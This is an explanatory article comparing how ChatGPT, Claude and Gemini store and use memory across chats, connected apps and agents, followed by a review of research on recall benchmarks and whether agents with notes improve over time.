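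OpenAI did not say how it achieved the reduction. It could have used a smaller model, run the process less often, or had it read only new chats. These would have different effects on quality, so free users might have got the same quality or a somewhat weaker version. The published scores don't help much in telling which, because OpenAI describes them as measuring memory for Plus and Pro users. On 12 June, OpenAI was still extending the new system to more plans and countries.

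### Changes from July to October 2026

Later updates mostly made memory available in more parts of ChatGPT and gave users more control over which sources it could use. From 8 July, the new version of ChatGPT's voice mode could use memory. By October, memory could draw on uploaded files and connected apps as well as past chats, depending on the user's plan and region.

In August OpenAI added Computer History, an optional feature of the Mac app for Pro, Business and Enterprise users. It records events from selected apps and websites, but not screenshots or sound, so that ChatGPT can help users continue a task without their having to explain it at length. This makes much more information about a person's work available to ChatGPT. The feature could log an afternoon of editing a spreadsheet, for example, even if the user never mentioned the spreadsheet in a chat.

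Other changes separated using memory from adding to it. Since 27 August, users have been able to start a temporary chat that draws on their existing memory but adds nothing to it. Locked chats, introduced on 20 October, are hidden from the ordinary chat history, and ChatGPT does not use new messages in them to personalise other chats while they are locked. A project can also have its own memory, closed to conversations outside the project, and since 14 August users have been able to change this setting after creating the project.

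OpenAI was more cautious with ChatGPT for Healthcare, where the new memory is off by default. An administrator can allow it, but OpenAI's agreement on handling patient data does not cover it, and OpenAI tells users not to enter patients' health information while using it.

On 29 September OpenAI introduced dots, agents that continue working towards a user's goal between conversations. Each has its own cloud computer, and eligible Pro and Business Premium users got them first. Since late October, some Pro users in the United States have been able to text their dot, which has the same memory by text and in the app. A dot might spend weeks on one job, which would give it far more opportunity than an ordinary chat to record what worked and what didn't. In the release notes, OpenAI describes its memory only as context that "carries over".

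## How does Claude's memory work?

Anthropic has built memory for Claude in three ways. From August 2025 the model could search a user's old chats. A month later, software also began writing a daily summary of those chats, which the model read at the start of each new one. In July 2026 Anthropic replaced the summary with short entries on separate topics, which the model reads and edits during a chat.

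Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who mentions that a project deadline has moved to September. With the newest design, the next chat has the new date, even though the user never said "remember this". The two earlier designs would have handled the remark differently.

| | Search | Daily summary | Topic entries |
|---|---|---|---|
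| First release | 11 Aug 2025 | 11 Sept 2025 | 10 July 2026 |
| What triggers a write | Nothing, beyond the usual saving of chats | A process that runs every 24 hours, or a request from the user | The model's own judgement during a chat, or a request from the user |
| What the software stores | The chats themselves | One summary of the user, plus one for each project | Short files, one for each topic |
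| What the model reads | Search results, if it searches | The summary, in every new chat | Entries, though Anthropic has not said how many or when |
| What the user can see or change | Each search, with links to the chats it found | The summary, which the user can edit | Every entry, which the user can edit or delete |

The search tools remained available after the summary and the entries were added, but only to paying customers. Free users got memory in March 2026, but in November, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* still listed search for paid plans only.

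### Searching old chats

The August 2025 feature gave Claude two tools for looking through the chats already in users' accounts, and stored nothing new. *Claude Memory* (Willison, 2025) lists the tools' names and descriptions, which Willison got by asking Claude. The conversation_search tool looks for relevant material in past chats, and recent_chats fetches chats in date order and can filter them by date or project. Khemani studied the same version and found no profile or list of facts, so each chat began with no personal information.

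Suppose a user mentions in one chat that a project's deadline has moved from August to September, then opens another chat and asks for a timeline of the remaining work. Neither date is in the model's context window. If the user adds "use the deadline we discussed", the model can search for the project's name, and the software places the matching passages in the context window. Without that hint, the model has to infer that an old chat might help. The search could also return six chats that mention August and one that mentions September, and the model would then have to identify the September chat as the latest.

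The user can see each search in the chat as it happens. Willison liked this, having been annoyed when ChatGPT's prewritten profile affected an image without warning. When a model keeps trying the same bad fix for a bug, Willison opens a new chat to clear the failed attempts out of the context window. Willison worried that automatic memory might carry them into the new chat.

### Two accounts from the same week

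In an analysis of Claude's memory published on 11 September 2025, Khemani wrote that Claude used "no AI-generated summaries or compressed profiles". But the same day, Anthropic announced AI-written summaries for Claude in *Bringing memory to teams at work*. Willison quoted Khemani's analysis the next day.

Khemani accurately described the August search feature. The summary was a second feature, which hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have studied on the day it launched. Willison added an update to the post, calling the announcement a "slightly confusing twist" and explaining that the new feature wasn't part of Willison's subscription. The settings screen in Anthropic's announcement has separate switches for searching chats and for generating memory from them. In a talk the following year, Khemani also said that search came first and the profile was added to it.

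Anthropic's own dates differ slightly too. Anthropic announced that the rollout to Team and Enterprise customers was starting that day, but its release notes list Enterprise plans a week later, on 18 September. Max and Pro subscribers began getting the summary in late October.

### The daily summary

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that users no longer had to ask Claude to recall something, as they had in August. Once a day, software summarised the user's chats and combined the summaries into one text, which went into the context window of every new chat outside a project. Anthropic stored both the individual summaries and the combined one. A detail therefore probably had to be selected twice, first for the summary of its own chat and then for the combined summary.

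Khemani estimated that the overall summary, written in complete sentences, was about 1,000 tokens long, or roughly a page and a half. That is a quarter of the length of Khemani's ChatGPT profile, but Claude's software rewrote the summary every 24 hours, while ChatGPT's rewrote the profile every few days. Khemani suggests that Anthropic was using relatively more of its computing to keep the text current, while OpenAI was using more to supply a longer text. This is a reasonable guess, but Khemani had no figures for how much computing either company used.

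If the user mentions the new deadline on Monday morning and asks for the timeline that afternoon, the model reads a summary from the night before, which may still give August. The model could then produce a timeline for the wrong month. Here the summary is worse than no memory, because a model without a date would probably have asked for one. By Tuesday afternoon the summary should say September, if the update process included the change.

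The user could avoid the wait by telling Claude to remember the new date, since such edits took effect from the next chat. Khemani found that an edit made the software rewrite the whole summary, and that users could see their earlier edits and remove any that no longer applied. Users could also view the summary in the settings, unlike ChatGPT's profile at the time. If a user deleted a chat, the software removed its contents from the summary within a day.

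Each project had its own summary, separate from those of other projects and from ordinary chats. Anthropic presented this separation as a safety measure to keep confidential discussions in one project from turning up elsewhere. VentureBeat reported that users could also download their memories one project at a time and take them to ChatGPT or Gemini.

Transfers into Claude worked much like Google's import tool. Willison (2026) quoted the prompt that Anthropic gave new users to paste into their old assistant. It instructs the assistant to list every stored entry with its date, in the user's own words where possible, without summarising or omitting anything. The list must include "corrections I've made to your behavior". A user who had repeatedly told ChatGPT to stop using exclamation marks could transfer that correction to Claude as one sentence, but only if ChatGPT had stored it.

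### Entries that the model edits during a chat

On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced the daily summary with entries that the model can change at any point in a conversation. If the project's entry gives an August deadline and the user mentions September in passing, the model can update the entry right then and read the new date in a chat opened a minute later. In the earlier notation, *m* changes during the conversation instead of overnight, and *w* stays the same under both designs.

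ChatGPT's saved memories of 2024 also came from the model writing notes during a chat, but that system mostly added new notes and let old ones become outdated. Claude can revise existing notes, and so can the user, by opening a topic in the settings. In Anthropic's example, a company has changed its name, the user corrects it in one file, and every later chat gets it right. A mistake by the model would also affect every later chat. If the user had said only that the deadline *might* move to September, and the model recorded the move as settled, later chats would use the wrong month until somebody noticed.

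Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had made roughly the opposite change, replacing notes that the model wrote during chats with a profile that a background process rewrites. A background process can compare many chats before it writes anything, while an entry that the model edits immediately is up to date for the next chat. Because the changes were opposite, it is hard to see either release as a further step along a single path towards an assistant that learns.

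Anthropic redesigned the memory feature but kept the same description of it. Its help page has separate sections for the old summary and the new entries, and both describe Claude with memory as a "knowledgeable collaborator that builds understanding over time". A forecaster could not have detected the redesign from that description.

Anthropic has not explained exactly how the entries reach the model. It publishes Claude's main system prompt. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports, based on Claude's answers, that unpublished blocks of text follow it, including notes on the memory system and the tools for past chats. A model's description of its own prompt can be wrong. The software might supply all the entries at the start of a chat, or only a list of topics, and the model would then open the ones it needs.

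Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has an automatic memory. According to Engineer's Codex's *Claude Code Now Remembers What It Learns Across Sessions*, it loads the first 200 lines of an index file into every session, and the model reads separate topic files when it needs them. Claude's consumer memory feature may work similarly. If so, it could store far more than a page and a half without making every chat longer, but the model could miss a fact by not opening the right file.

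The new design has more trouble with facts that become outdated without anybody mentioning it. After September, a user may never bring up the project again, and Anthropic's help page does not describe a background process that would mark the deadline as past. The model may be able to work this out when it next reads the entry. MemoryPlugin's *See everything Claude remembers about you*, published by a company that sells its own memory service, reports that exported entries are text files with names like "/preferences.md", each with the time of its last update. If the model also receives those times, they should help it infer that an old deadline has passed.

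When Claude's memory was a daily summary, deleting a chat also removed its information from the memory. Now a memory entry remains after its chat is deleted, and the user has to delete it separately. Companies that delete their chats after a fixed period can apply the same limit to most memory entries. The software then removes any entry that has not changed for that long, which would include accurate ones that never needed updating.

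Anthropic had moved most users to the new system by the end of August. Users who thought something was missing after the move could export the old daily summary until 9 September, paste it into a chat and highlight the missing part. A few organisations still had the daily summary in November.

### What Claude leaves out

By default, Claude does not save entries about health, race, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar subjects. A user can turn on a setting that allows these entries, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves one. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude removes those entries.

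Anthropic's example of a useful sensitive memory is a gluten allergy, which matters when planning a week's meals. Allergies therefore count as sensitive, so Claude may not remember a user's nut allergy under the default settings. The first time Claude declines to save sensitive information, it shows a notice from which the user can change the setting. Some information is off limits under any setting, including criminal history, immigration status, bank account numbers and identity document numbers.

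These are Anthropic's rules, and Claude may not always follow them. ChatGPT seems to have followed a similar rule only loosely. Claude users can at least check whether it does, since Anthropic says the settings page lists everything Claude remembers.

### Cowork and projects

Until August 2026, Claude's memory did not extend to Cowork, the agent that Anthropic released in January for longer tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet or presentation. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* called the earlier memories "fragmented", partly by design. Since 25 August, chat and Cowork have shared one set of entries, but Cowork uses memory only when it runs on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's own computer.

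A user organising a conference can now work out the agenda in a chat, then ask Cowork to draw up the budget, and Cowork will already have the city, the speakers and the number of attendees. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user explains once how their team defines its metrics, and Cowork applies those definitions in every later quarterly review it prepares. A new employee would have to learn the same definitions, so this is closer to knowledge of a job than to a personal preference, though the user still had to supply it.

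Anthropic has also loosened the separation between projects, which it once presented as a safeguard. At the end of August, each project still had its own separate memory. By November, chats in a project also drew on the user's general memory, and chats outside the project could use what it had saved. Projects still could not read one another's memories directly. A user who wants the old separation has to turn off a setting on the project's page.

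### Memory for developers' agents

In autumn 2025, Anthropic released a separate memory tool for developers who build their own software with its models. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a folder of files that the model can list, read, create, edit, rename and delete. The model writes the commands, and the developer's software carries them out and stores the files wherever the developer chooses.

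In Anthropic's worked example, someone asks for help replying to a customer service ticket. The model lists the folder and finds two files, one with customer service guidelines and one with refund policies. It opens the guidelines, reads that it should address customers by their first name, and offers to draft the reply. It doesn't need the refund policies yet, so it leaves that file unopened, and the policies take up no space in the context window.

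Anthropic adds an instruction to the system prompt: "ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE". It then tells the model to record its progress as it works, because its context window might be reset at any moment. For a long software project, Anthropic suggests that the model use the first session to write a progress log and a checklist of features. In each later session, the model reads both, works on one feature and updates the log before the session ends. It should tick off a feature only after testing that it works, because in the next session it will have little information besides the log.

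In April 2026 Anthropic added memory to Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that several agents can share one store of files under different permissions. For example, a company might give all its agents a read-only store of general policies and a separate writable store for each customer.

The following month, Anthropic released "dreaming" for agents, a feature with the same name as OpenAI's background process. It was a research preview that developers had to request. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the feature on 6 May, and a third-party guide, *Claude Managed Agents*, gives the same date. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) confirms the feature but is dated 19 May.

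Anthropic's dreaming is a scheduled process that reads the records of past sessions along with the existing memory, looks for patterns and reorganises the memory accordingly. With *S*₁ to *S*ₖ as the records of *k* sessions,

*m*′ = *g*(*m*, *S*₁, …, *S*ₖ)

The sessions can belong to different agents, so the process can find patterns that no single agent would have noticed. For example, if one agent fails to open a certain type of file on Monday and another fails in the same way on Wednesday, the process can use both sessions to write a warning for all the agents. Developers can let it change the memory automatically or check the changes first. Anthropic calls such agents "self-improving", which is accurate only if the notes lead to better work. Anthropic describes changes to the stored text but none to the model's weights.

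OpenAI's dreaming process writes about one person, mainly so that ChatGPT can take their plans and tastes into account. Anthropic's dreaming process is for work that many agents share, and it looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes and the methods that agents tend to settle on. The Claude app's documented memory features don't include such a process. If Claude finds a good way to repair one user's spreadsheet, it might save a note in that user's memory, but that note won't help the next person with the same problem.

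## How does Gemini's memory work?

Gemini's memory began much like ChatGPT's, with facts that users asked it to keep. Since January 2026 it has also been able to use email, photos, searches and YouTube history from accounts the user connects. Most of this material never appeared in a chat, and there is far too much of it for a model to read at once. Much of Google's work on memory has therefore gone into choosing what the model should read for each question.

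### From saved facts to connected apps

In November 2024 Google let paying subscribers save information about themselves, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", either on a settings page or by asking Gemini to remember it. Gemini indicated when it used a saved entry.

Three months later, Gemini could also use old chats. In *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, Citron (2025) wrote that it could use information from "relevant chats" to answer a question about something the user had already discussed or to summarise an earlier conversation. The phrase "relevant chats" suggests retrieval.

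In March 2025 Google began testing a Gemini feature that drew on people's Search history. Users had to pick "Personalization (experimental)" from the menu of models and give permission. The model then checked whether past searches would improve its answer. This was the first of these features to use information from outside Gemini.

The "personal context" feature of August 2025 again drew on past chats, but users no longer had to ask about them. In one of Google's examples, a user who has discussed a comic book asks for "a birthday party theme that's unique to me", and Gemini suggests one based on their favourite character. Google turned this setting on by default. It also introduced temporary chats, which Gemini does not use for personalisation. The feature later launched in Britain as Memory, also on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the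 UK*.

Personal Intelligence, which Google announced on 14 January 2026, added Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. It is off by default, and the user chooses which apps to connect.

### Choosing from more data than the model can read

Gemini 3, the model behind Gemini at the time, had a context window of 1 million tokens. According to Google's paper on building Personal Intelligence, a user's emails and photos alone often exceed that "by orders of magnitude". If a user's data is 100 times the size of the window, the model can read at most 1% of it for any one reply. The real share is probably much smaller, because reading more text takes longer and costs more.

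Google calls its solution "context packing". The software finds information that seems useful for a request, condenses it and puts the result in the context window. This is the selection step *r*(*m*, *x*) from earlier, with condensing added and a much larger store, *D*, in place of *m*. *D* is everything Gemini has permission to use, including chats and connected apps.

Gemini first determines whether personal information would help answer a question. It would not help with a question about the boiling point of water, for example, and Google says such questions get a faster answer. For a more personal question, the user may see the word "Personalizing" while Gemini prepares its answer.

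The model then makes tool calls to search the user's data. Google says these searches build on its research into dense retrieval, a way of searching by meaning. In a typical system of this kind, software converts each stored passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the search request in the same way and looks for the closest matches. A common measure of closeness is

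sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

where *q* is the list for the search request and *d* the list for a stored passage. The result is near 1 when the two lists point in almost the same direction. A search for hotel bookings can therefore find an email that says "we look forward to your two-night stay" and never uses the word "hotel". Google has not published the details of how Gemini ranks what it finds.

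One search may depend on the result of another. In Google's example, a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. The model must first find the trip in recent emails to identify the city. It can also search for places the user has saved and for past restaurant reservations, to find out what they like. It then combines these details with public information about restaurants near the hotel.

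Even with a good search engine, the model can miss important information if it doesn't search for the right things. Suppose the user's sister is coming on the trip and mentioned in an email that she is on crutches. A search for hotels and restaurants could easily miss that email, though it may matter more than any old reservation.

### Buying tyres

Woodward, the Google vice president who runs the Gemini app, described using Personal Intelligence in the queue at a tyre shop. The family's 2019 Honda minivan needed new tyres, and Woodward didn't know the size.

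| What Woodward needed | Where Gemini found it |
|---|---|
| The tyre size | Vehicle specifications that, as Woodward says, "any chatbot can find" |
| A reason to consider all-weather tyres | Family road trips to Oklahoma, in Google Photos |
| Ratings and prices | Woodward doesn't say, but presumably the web |
| The licence plate number | A picture in Google Photos |
| The van's exact trim (its version of the model) | Gmail |

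Woodward first asked about the tyres. Gemini gave the size and suggested one option for daily driving and another for all-weather conditions, mentioning the road trips. At the counter, Woodward also asked for the van's licence plate number. The software had to find a picture of the van among the family's photos, and the model had to read the number off the plate. The number also had to come from the van's own plate, since a photo taken in a car park might show several.

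A memory built from chats alone would have included the plate number only if Woodward had once typed it or uploaded the picture. Personal Intelligence could get it from a photo, even one taken for another purpose. Google chose this example for a launch announcement, so it can't show how often such requests succeed.

### Knowing things the user never said

Connected accounts let Gemini give personal answers to someone who has hardly used it. ChatGPT's 2025 profile of a user took time to develop, but a new Gemini user with ten years of Gmail could ask about an old trip in their first chat.

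The data can also change outside the user's chats with Gemini. If an airline emails a new departure time, the model can find that email the next time the user asks about the flight, without needing a note from an earlier chat. But the old confirmation is still in the inbox, so the model may have to determine which time is current.

Google also draws conclusions from the data in advance. *About personalization with Connected Apps* explains that Google uses the data to create "personal insights" about users, their relationships and the people around them. To connect Photos, a user must turn on face grouping and choose which face is theirs. Software can then infer where the user has been from the times and places of photos that show that face. It can also use the other people in the photos to help infer the user's relationships.

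Gemini therefore combines search with a synthesised profile. Google says on its help page that if a user deletes an email, Gemini's answers may not reflect the deletion until days later. This suggests that Gemini stores something separate from the original data.

ChatGPT could also draw on connected apps by October 2026, so the products have become more alike. But a chat profile mostly records what people said while asking for help. An inbox is full of receipts, newsletters and messages from other people, and much of the difficulty in using it is working out what those records mean.

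### The mistakes Google lists

Google's paper includes an unusually long list of known failures. In several of them, Gemini infers too much from a genuine record. For example, somebody buys heavy metal tickets as a birthday present for their brother, and Gemini infers from the receipt that the buyer likes heavy metal. In another case, somebody returns a book the day after buying it, and Gemini recommends the sequel. Woodward adds the example of a parent who doesn't love golf but appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course because their son plays.

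Better search could help with the book, since there is probably an email about the refund. It would help less with the golf photos, because there may be no document explaining why the parent was there. The user could tell Gemini, but only after noticing the mistake.

Gemini can also remember a fact about a user correctly but give it too much weight, which Google calls "tunnel vision". For example, someone who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, and Gemini considers only running socks. In cases like these, an assistant that knew less about the user might have given a better answer.

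Gemini can also get timing and family relationships wrong. It may treat an upcoming application deadline as past, or mistake someone's mother for their grandmother. It might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left, because years of emails and photographs would support the suggestion and few records may clearly show the separation.

Searches can also miss things. When a user asks for a summary of last month's activities, Gemini may have information about only a fraction of them, and the summary could still look complete.

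Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections, which is its most relevant failure for anyone interested in learning. In Google's example, a user says "I don't usually eat steak", and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse. Google says this happens more often with ambiguous prompts, and "usually" is somewhat ambiguous, but most people would expect a human assistant to remember. Google does not say whether Gemini failed to store the remark, failed to find it, or found it and gave it too little weight.

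Google gives no failure rates for Gemini's memory, although OpenAI published scores for its own rebuilt memory, so it is hard to tell whether a user would see these mistakes daily or only rarely.

### What Google trains on

Google says it does not train its models directly on a user's Gmail inbox or Photos library. Woodward writes that "we don't train our systems to learn your license plate number". Google aims to train them to find the number when asked. On this account, the number belongs in *D* and the general skill of finding such numbers in *w*.

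The text of an email can still become training material, although Google says it first takes steps to reduce the personal information. Woodward's announcement describes training on prompts and responses, after steps to filter or obscure personal data. Google's paper also includes in the training data the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that Gemini uses to answer. According to a help page for the version of Personal Intelligence in Google Search, when an email is short or especially relevant, the summary "may just be the email". The help page for Gemini has the same explanation.

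Users can stop Google from training on their future chats by turning off a setting called Keep Activity. But when Personal Intelligence launched, it required the setting to be on, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that Gmail and other Workspace apps are still unavailable in Gemini without it. Human reviewers read a sample of the chats, and Google keeps the reviewed ones for up to three years.

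Gemini's memory features, like ChatGPT's, don't give each user their own model. A later model may be better at finding things in photos, but it would still need to search Woodward's photos to find the plate.

### Agents and daily briefs

On 19 May 2026 Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out tasks using a person's apps and files. Google released it first to trusted testers and planned a beta for US subscribers to the expensive Ultra plan in the following weeks. From 30 June, Ultra subscribers could also use it on a Mac to organise folders and build documents from their own files. By October, Google was calling it Tasks in Gemini.

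The agent can use connected apps and Personal Intelligence to understand a task. It works with a web browser and a computer that Google runs remotely, and saves text files and code on that computer. Google says it uses this data partly to make the browser and computer easier to use in future chats. A script that Gemini wrote to sort one month's invoices might therefore still be there the next month. That would be a different kind of memory from a list of the user's tastes. Google doesn't say in its privacy notice whether Gemini improves such files as it gains experience.

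On the same day, Google announced Daily Brief for subscribers in the United States. It reads a user's connected apps and Gemini chats and produces a morning summary of priorities and suggested next steps.

Daily Brief makes selection harder because the user hasn't asked a question. When Woodward asked for a licence plate, the request indicated what to look for. For Daily Brief, the software has to work out which of yesterday's emails matter without a request to guide it. A mistake about a deadline could also do more damage, since a user who relies on the brief may never open the original email.

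Google extended the Personal Intelligence beta to most of the world, but not to the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria. In October, Google Japan presented a new link between Personal Intelligence and users' Google Maps search history and saved places, according to *Gemini「パーソナル インテリジェンス」Google マップ追加&カレンダー連携強化* (石井, 2026) on the Japanese technology blog Jetstream.

### Checking what Gemini knows

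At first, users had no simple way to remove a fact that Gemini had picked up from a connected app. They had to disconnect the app and also delete every chat that contained the fact, because Gemini could otherwise find it again in either place.

In November 2026 Google introduced Memory summary, a page that sorts what Gemini knows about users into categories such as relationships, work and interests. Users can edit the text, describe the change they want in ordinary language, or look through past changes. Google officially limits the feature to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere (*Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, 2026). According to *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi and AssembleDebug, 2026), Google was also preparing a separate page for text and images that users had explicitly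 asked Gemini to remember.

The summary can include health details. Google warns in its privacy notice that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats when Memory is on, whereas Claude does not save entries on such subjects by default.

In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) describes telling Gemini in an Afrikaans chat about having two cats, which the summary listed in English. After Ellis asked for this fact to be removed, Gemini could no longer say how many cats Ellis had, but it still remembered that Ellis had made a change concerning cats.

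The fact in this test came from a single chat. It might be harder to remove for someone whose inbox contains years of vet bills, because a later search of the inbox could turn up the cats again.

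## Does an assistant with memory get better at its work over time?

An assistant can remember a lot about a user's work without getting better at doing that work. Suppose a user asks for an expense report every month. By June the assistant may know the user's department, manager and preferred layout but still put hotel bills in the wrong column, as it did in January.

Researchers have mostly tested recall and improvement separately. Recall tests check whether an assistant can produce a fact from an earlier chat. Improvement tests compare an agent that keeps notes on its past tasks with the same agent starting fresh each time. The notes often help, but the gains vary a lot and sometimes disappear when researchers change the model or the order of the tasks.

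### How a recall test works

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of 500 questions, each with its own chat history. For each question, the researchers wrote the facts needed to answer it, then had a language model play both sides of conversations that mentioned those facts in passing. For example, the simulated user would ask about car insurance instead of announcing "I bought a new car last month". Software then placed these conversations among unrelated ones to make a history of about 115,000 tokens, or 1.5 million in the longer version.

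The system reads the history one chat at a time and gets the question at the end. Some questions need a single detail, while others require the system to combine several chats, work out dates or notice that a fact has changed. Thirty questions are about something the user never mentioned, so the right answer is that the system doesn't know.

In August 2024, people tried 97 of the questions on ChatGPT by hand, using short histories of three to six chats. ChatGPT got 58% right with GPT-4o and 71% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. When GPT-4o had the whole history in its context window instead, it got 92%. Since the model could usually answer when it had the text, most of the failures came from gaps in what ChatGPT's memory had kept. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as the chats went on.

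Scores have since risen, at least for specialised memory software. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports published scores of 68% to 85% on LongMemEval, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test. These figures don't show how well today's ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would do. *Beyond Recall* also notes that every answer in the test is a fact somebody stated in the conversation. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show that a system had worked out how the user thinks.

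Ordinary marking can also miss outdated facts in a reply. If a user has moved from Leeds to York, a reply that mentions both cities contains the right answer and might pass. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* describes a stricter score based on whether a reply includes the relevant current facts and leaves out the old ones. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) uses simulated conversations in which people add, change and delete facts.

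Most recall tests ask for a fact directly, which is easier than real use. For example, someone planning a dinner doesn't usually ask "Am I vegetarian?" first. *MemUse* (2026) therefore mainly scores whether an ordinary reply shows memory of the earlier topic, and uses direct questions as a secondary check.

### Recall in the products themselves

The most recent test of the consumer products was a privacy audit, *FORGETMENOT*. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) created free accounts for two invented users on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and two other assistants. About 83 personal facts about each user came up during ordinary requests, with no instruction to remember them.

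The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the memory, so that an assistant could use only what it had stored separately. They checked the memory settings, asked the assistant what it remembered, and asked about each fact directly. Finally, they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that turned up at least once | 80.7% | 33.7% | 31.3% |
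| Facts visible in the memory settings | 39.8% | 0% | 25.3% |
| Facts given when asked what it remembered | 31.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Replies to direct questions that gave the fact | 35.0% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| The same, after deleting chats and memory | 26.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

ChatGPT kept by far the most, but gave the fact in only about a third of its replies to direct questions. A user who asked once and got nothing could easily conclude that ChatGPT had forgotten something it would produce on another try. Across all five assistants and all the study's runs, keeping the chats only modestly increased how often direct questions got the fact, from 23.8% to 27.5%.

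A higher score isn't necessarily better, because the facts included health problems and identity numbers, which Claude in particular leaves out of its memory by default. Some of the missing answers were probably refusals. The products were also changing. OpenAI gave paying users its rebuilt memory first, so these free ChatGPT accounts may well have had the older version, and Anthropic replaced Claude's daily summary in the middle of the test.

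It is more worrying that ChatGPT still gave the fact in more than a quarter of its replies after the researchers had deleted everything. OpenAI had warned that material from old chats might keep coming up for a few days, so a longer wait might have lowered the figure.

### Remembering how a workplace runs

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, comes closer to measuring what a colleague learns at work. It replaces the personal chats with records of agents working on websites, including an online shop's admin pages and a system for handling office requests. Its 451 questions cover where things are, what happens when someone clicks a button, the steps in common procedures, and recurring problems that would catch out a newcomer. The longest histories contain about 115 million tokens.

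Without the records, the best model scored 14.1%. A low score was expected because the researchers had removed questions that strong models could easily answer from general knowledge. The best memory system, which saved the records as files and had a coding agent search them for evidence, scored 72.5%. An ordinary coding agent with the same files scored 69.3%, and the strongest standard retrieval system scored 48.5%.

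Questions about recurring problems were especially hard. When the researchers gave a coding agent only the records that contained the answer, it correctly answered 98.6% of questions about fixed details of a website but 51.7% of those about recurring problems. The agent can find a button's position in a record, but to explain why a form keeps failing, it may have to work out a cause that nobody wrote down.

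These were all research systems, and they only answered questions. An agent that can explain why a form fails will probably be better at filling it in, but the test doesn't measure whether it is.

### Do notes make an agent more successful?

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly with an agent that worked through 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of jobs on realistic websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. After each task, a model judged whether the agent had succeeded, without seeing the correct answer, and wrote down some general lessons, which were strategies after a success and warnings after a failure. Before the next task, software searched for the most relevant lessons and added them to the agent's system prompt. Anthropic's dreaming process for developers' agents works in a broadly similar way.

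Memory raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 7.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 4.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also needed fewer steps. Because the tasks were all different, the lessons seem to have carried over from one task to another, though often between tasks on the same websites.

Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce later got a much less encouraging result with the same method in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). They used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and ran each experiment three times. They also told the model that wrote the lessons whether the agent had really succeeded, which should have made the lessons easier to write. On WebArena, the success rate was only 1.5 points higher with the lessons (56.3% versus 54.8%), a difference that could easily be chance.

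The researchers then shuffled the tasks. WebArena's usual order runs roughly from easy to hard, which gives an agent a chance to collect sound lessons before it needs them. In random order, the agent with notes scored 4.5 points lower than the agent without notes. Users' requests don't arrive in order of difficulty, so the shuffled result is probably the better guide to everyday use.

Some of the lessons were wrong for the situation. The agent could only use a web browser, but its notes repeatedly included advice to call the website's API, a way for programs to exchange data directly. A new agent would not have had this advice. When Ye and colleagues gave the note-writing model more feedback and a clearer description of the environment and tasks, they recovered 31% of the loss.

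On the same 684 tasks as the older experiment, GPT-5-mini without notes got 55.3%, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had got with notes. The two teams used different agent software, so the comparison is rough, but using a newer model seems to have improved the score at least as much as adding notes had.

### Practising the same task and meeting a new one

Results from giving an agent notes look better when it can retry the same task. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent 97 customer service tasks at a simulated bank, four times each. All three work for the company that sells the memory system used in the experiment. Even without memory, the agent could search about 700 policy documents, so any gain from memory was in addition to the benefit of ordinary retrieval.

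In one version, the agent learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and Mistral Large's average success rate rose to 1.6 times its level without memory. In another version, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, and the rate rose to 2.6 times its level without memory. With the same corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

This is a bit like letting a student see the answers and sit the same exam again. On first attempts, when the agent could have had at most some notes from other tasks, it did about as well as without memory. The gains appeared on later attempts at the same tasks, so they are little evidence of whether a lesson from one customer's lost card would help with another customer's mortgage. Even after getting corrections, Mistral Large solved only 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, and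 it failed every attempt at the other 62.

The notes helped even when a different model had built them up. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 points when it used Claude Sonnet 5's notes, and Claude's rose by 6.6 points when it used Mistral's notes.

Better evidence on new tasks comes from *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026). The researchers wrote notes based on failures in 16 training tasks, then tested them on 86 tasks they hadn't used to write the notes. The notes raised the success rate by 9 to 17 points on these tasks, but produced no clear gain on a separate set of airline tasks. The researchers concluded that the notes helped where the new tasks still contained the kind of failure the notes were meant to fix.

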